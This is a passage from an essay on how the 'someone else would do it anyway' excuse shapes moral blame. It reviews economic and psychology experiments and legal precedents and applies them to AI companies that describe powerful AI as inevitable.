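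In the first experiment, 50 participants judged villagers and 50 judged gears in a machine. The more replacements a villager or gear had, the lower its responsibility rating, and the largest drop came between having none and having one. Two further experiments also varied how likely the replacements were to be available, with similar results. The replacement model best fitted the judgments of 32 of the 50 participants who judged villagers in the first experiment. The other 18 were closer to a simpler rule that everyone who helped was equally responsible.

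The effect was fairly small. The model fitted to the first experiment predicts a responsibility rating of about 88 points for a villager whom nobody could replace and about 60 for one whom somebody else was certain to replace. In the third experiment, the same change lowered the rating from about 75 to 59. Being completely replaceable thus lowered a person's responsibility rating by between a fifth and a third.

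Suppose people judge AI companies in the same way, and a chief executive's speech persuades them that the chance of a rival building the same AI is 90% instead of 70%. The company's rating would fall by three to six points out of 100. A speech would have to change people's beliefs much more to have a large effect on blame, and many people already know that several companies are competing.

Real blame for an AI disaster could work differently, because every ship in these experiments was a success. Wu and Gerstenberg expect replaceability to reduce blame for bad outcomes too, but they did not test this. They also note that people's judgements may depend on how good a job the replacement would have done. This would help a company that has persuaded the public that its rivals are equally capable but less careful. People would blame the company less for the danger because they would think it easy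 to replace, and give it more credit for its safety work because they would think it hard to replace in that role.

Wu and Gerstenberg cite research in which people held those who made a decision more responsible than those who carried it out, possibly because someone else could easily have carried it out. By that logic, calling powerful AI inevitable might protect junior employees, such as an engineer at OpenAI, from blame more than it protects bosses such as Altman.

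### What people do when refusing seems pointless

People also use the replacement excuse when they judge their own actions. This matters for AI because researchers, investors and executives must decide whether to take part. Economists have studied such decisions by paying people to do things those people consider wrong.

In the best-known study, published in 2013, Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered each participant a choice between €10 and the life of a healthy mouse. If the participant took the money, the experimenters gassed the mouse. The mice were left over from animal research and would otherwise have died, but participants learned this only afterwards. When people decided alone, 46% took the money. In a two-person market, a seller and a buyer could divide €20 if they agreed to let the mouse die, and 72% of sellers would accept €10 or less. In a larger market with nine sellers and seven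 buyers, 76% of sellers would, according to the Common Cause Foundation's *The Mouse Paradigm*.

Falk and Szech thought markets let people share their guilt and tell themselves that their choice makes little difference. In a 2013 University of Bonn press release, *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values*, Falk called the argument that someone else will buy or sell "a general characteristic of markets". Szech added that market conditions made little difference when people traded goods with no moral significance, because they had nothing to excuse.

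But the excuse that someone else would make the sale can't explain most of the difference. In the two-person market, a seller who refused to trade saved the mouse, because no other seller could take over. A refusal could pass the sale to someone else only in the larger market, and the share rose by only four percentage points there.

Markets may not explain it either. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, noticed that people in Falk and Szech's markets played ten rounds, while those who decided alone decided only once. They ran a similar experiment with 666 participants in Zurich, who could take money for themselves or let the experimenters pay 60 Swiss francs for a leprosy patient's surgery. Both in a market and outside it, some people played one round and others played ten. The table shows the share who would give up the donation for 10 francs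 or less. It includes people who played ten rounds if they did so in any round.

| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No market | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Two-person market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

The market made almost no difference in a single round and no statistically significant difference over ten. People who play ten rounds have ten chances to give in, which helps explain the higher figures on the right. When Bartling and colleagues used each person's median price instead of the lowest, both shares were about 57% after ten rounds, still higher than after one. This is possibly because people who behave well in some rounds feel entitled to behave worse in others.

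For AI, this suggests that facing the same choice repeatedly could weaken people's scruples even without the replacement excuse. A company that releases a new model every few months has to decide each time whether its safety tests are good enough. It may hold back several times and then release a model despite doubts about its tests.

### When nobody thinks they are decisive

*Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) tested the replacement excuse more directly. Of the 252 participants, 124 decided alone whether to take €10 and let one mouse die. The other 128 decided in groups of eight, with eight mice per group, without knowing what the others had chosen. Everyone who chose the money received €10, but if even one person in a group chose it, all eight mice died.

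Of those who decided alone, 46.0% took the money, compared with 58.6% of those in groups. But every group had at least one person who took the money, so all the groups' mice died. Even if people in groups had refused as often as those who decided alone, the chance that the other seven members of a person's group would all refuse would have been 0.54⁷, or about 1.3%. A person who refused would therefore nearly always have given up €10 without saving any mice.

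Many participants didn't realise this. A quarter thought there was more than a 35% chance that all seven others had refused. Those who thought they were more likely to be decisive were more likely to refuse, as one would expect if people refuse because they hope to make a difference. But the researchers asked about these beliefs just after the decision, so some people may have adjusted their beliefs to fit what they had done.

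Falk and colleagues estimate that about 14% of participants would have refused whatever the others did. They expect that nearly all the rest would take the money if they learned how rarely one refusal mattered. They found the same pattern in a second experiment, where people chose between €10 for themselves and €15 for a charity that helps children with cancer. When people decided one after another, hardly anyone gave to the charity after learning that somebody before them had taken the money.

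The rule that one person can spoil everything resembles a strong version of the inevitability claim, in which a single company is enough to bring about powerful AI. In that situation, telling people the truth about how little their refusal matters makes them less likely to refuse. AI leaders who say that nobody can stop AI may have a similar effect on their own researchers, especially those who refuse to take part because they hope it will help. But the experiment left out most of what makes refusal useful in real life, because participants couldn't talk to each other, make an agreement or set a public example.

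### The excuse in one sentence

In the mouse experiments, the researchers changed the situation itself. AI leaders can only change how people think about theirs, so the nearest comparison is an experiment in which only the words change. *Excuse My Behavior* (Danzer and Holzmann, 2025) reports one with 2,414 people in Germany. One choice was between an €85 flight from Munich to Paris, which would emit 180 kg of carbon dioxide, and a €110 train journey, which would emit 24 kg. The journeys were imaginary, but one choice had real consequences for a fifth of the participants. Those who had chosen the flight got €25, and for those who had chosen the train, the researchers paid for an equivalent cut in emissions.

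Some participants read only the basic choice. Others also read that both the flight and the train would definitely run and that other people faced the same decision. A third group read all of this plus a sentence saying that the flight would take place anyway and that if they didn't take it, "someone else might take it instead".

The facts alone made no significant difference. People who read the extra sentence were 5.5 percentage points more likely to choose the flight than those who read only the basic choice. Across the whole sample, 35% chose it. The extra sentence also made people think that more of the other participants would fly. A similar sentence had about the same effect on the choice between an ordinary and an organic cotton shirt, though the evidence there was weaker. It had no clear effect on whether people bought apples from New Zealand or Germany.

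A fourth group read that if they did not take the flight, their seat might stay empty. This excuse worked better and raised the share who chose the flight by 12.1 percentage points. People may have felt they were preventing waste, a more respectable motive than taking something before somebody else does. AI leaders can make a similar appeal by talking about the diseases AI could cure, because restraint then looks wasteful as well as pointless.

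These results are preliminary, and buying a plane ticket is very different from building powerful AI. Still, the results suggest that people don't always draw the convenient conclusion on their own from the facts. A leader who spells out that a rival would do the work may influence employees more than one who only describes AI as the next stage of history.

### When people already think something is wrong

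The excuse that someone else would do it anyway may work less well against a clear moral rule. Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, ran a series of experiments in which a person who turned down a selfish but profitable option might see somebody else take it. An earlier version (2017) reports that people did not use the excuse when a social norm condemned the selfish choice, but were more inclined to be selfish when there was no such norm. The published version concludes only that the results are consistent with norms limiting the excuse.

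However, Danzer and Holzmann describe a later market experiment in which people agreed that the selfish choice was wrong but made it anyway once they had the replacement excuse. Falk and Szech's participants probably already knew that killing a healthy mouse for €10 was questionable. A norm may therefore help more when people expect others to follow it, or when breaking it has bad consequences for them.

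People outside the laboratory also use the excuse for things that most people condemn. In October 2016 Boris Johnson, then the British foreign secretary, opposed suspending arms sales to Saudi Arabia despite allegations of war crimes in Yemen. Falk and colleagues report that he said Britain would be "vacating a space that would rapidly be filled by other Western countries", and that those countries would have fewer scruples. Careful AI companies make the same argument about their rivals. Andrew Fastow, who went to prison for his part in the fraud at the energy company Enron, said that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it".

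Norms about AI are still forming. Most people would condemn a company that knowingly released a model that helped terrorists build biological weapons, and few would accept the excuse that a rival was about to do the same. People agree much less about whether it is wrong to train a more capable model before anyone knows how to control it. If Bartling and Özdemir are right, the replacement excuse should be most persuasive in cases like the second. Critics would then benefit from establishing that some actions are wrong for any company, as well as disputing whether they are inevitable.

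### Learning to like what is coming

People could also blame developers less because they start to like an outcome they expect. Just before the 2000 American presidential election, the psychologists Aaron Kay, Maria Jimenez and John Jost gave people different information about whether George W. Bush or Al Gore was likely to win. Their 2002 paper, *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, reports that Democrats and Republicans rated a candidate as more desirable if they thought he was more likely to win, even when he belonged to the other party. People with no strong interest in the result did not show this shift.

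If AI has the same effect, people who care about it should like it more once they become convinced that it is coming, and so have less to blame anyone for. But polls show little sign that Americans have come to like it. In a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute in July 2023, 72% of voters wanted AI development to slow down and 8% wanted it to speed up. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 59% of American adults had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly.

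These polls measured people's wishes and trust, but not their beliefs about what is possible or who is to blame. Someone who wants AI to slow down may still think nobody can slow it, and may feel resigned without blaming the companies any less. The polls also can't show what people would think if AI leaders had never called AI inevitable.

None of the experiments described here measures how much people blame an AI company after hearing that AI is inevitable. A direct test would not be difficult. Researchers could show some people the statement "AI will arrive whatever we do" and others "we have decided to build AI", then describe the same serious accident to everyone and ask them to rate the responsibility of the company, its rivals, the government and the people who used the system. Some should also read that AI will arrive *unless* governments act, because that might increase blame.

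The study would need a large sample. If ratings on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 25, as they often do, the study would need roughly 270 people per group to detect a six-point difference reliably, and about 1,100 per group to detect a three-point one. A null result from a small experiment would therefore be weak evidence that there is no effect.

When leaders say that AI could kill everyone and that they will build it anyway, they admit that they know about the danger. After a disaster, that admission could also make people angrier with them than if they had said nothing, which might surprise the critics.

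### How courts and officials assign responsibility

Courts decide who is responsible by their own rules, which leave little room for the replacement excuse. In a 1932 American case, the owners of two tugboats argued that hardly any tugs carried the radio receivers that would have warned their crews of a storm. The court still held them liable for the barges they lost, and Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. An AI company that skipped an obvious safety test could be negligent even if all its rivals skipped it too.

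Courts have also dealt with cases where nobody can tell which company caused the harm. Many American companies sold DES, a drug for pregnant women that caused cancer in some of their daughters. When the daughters fell ill years later, they often could not find out which company had made the pills their mothers took. In 1980 California's Supreme Court allowed one daughter to sue the manufacturers of a large part of the supply, each of which could owe damages in proportion to its sales. Each company could have argued that a competitor would have sold the same pills, but the court treated that as a reason to divide the damages among them rather than excuse them all.

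Since January 2026, California has also barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing, as a defense in a civil case, that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care or that they didn't cause the harm.

Some plaintiffs use competition as an argument against the developer. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his death. They claimed that OpenAI had rushed its safety tests of GPT-4o to launch ahead of Google. OpenAI denied responsibility. An AI leader might mention pressure from rivals to explain why a company could not wait, but the Raines cited it as evidence that OpenAI had put its market position ahead of their son's safety.

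Lawsuits like this one concern a particular product and a particular injury, so a court can decide them without asking whether powerful AI was inevitable. That makes them a poor way to hold anyone responsible for the race as a whole. Courts also mostly act after harm has happened, and no company could pay for the damage from a global catastrophe.

Governments can act earlier, but the American government has tried to leave the responsibility with the companies. In an interview published on 3 October 2026, soon after several AI leaders called for a slowdown, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained of "alarmism without solutions". He said that "the people at the labs" have to accept responsibility (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). When the interviewer mentioned that executives were asking for regulation, he answered, "Well, then they should slow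 down."

So years of inevitability language had not convinced Bessent, at least, that developers were blameless or unable to stop. He had his own reason to call them responsible, since the more responsibility the companies bear, the less the government has to do. He also said in the same interview that "We cannot lose our lead to the Chinese". But American companies that followed his advice together would put that lead at risk, and they would need the government's help to coordinate without risking a breach of competition law. Amodei wants a law because he thinks companies can't slow down enough by themselves, while Bessent wants them to slow down voluntarily so that no law is needed. As long as there is neither a law nor a voluntary slowdown, each side can blame the other.
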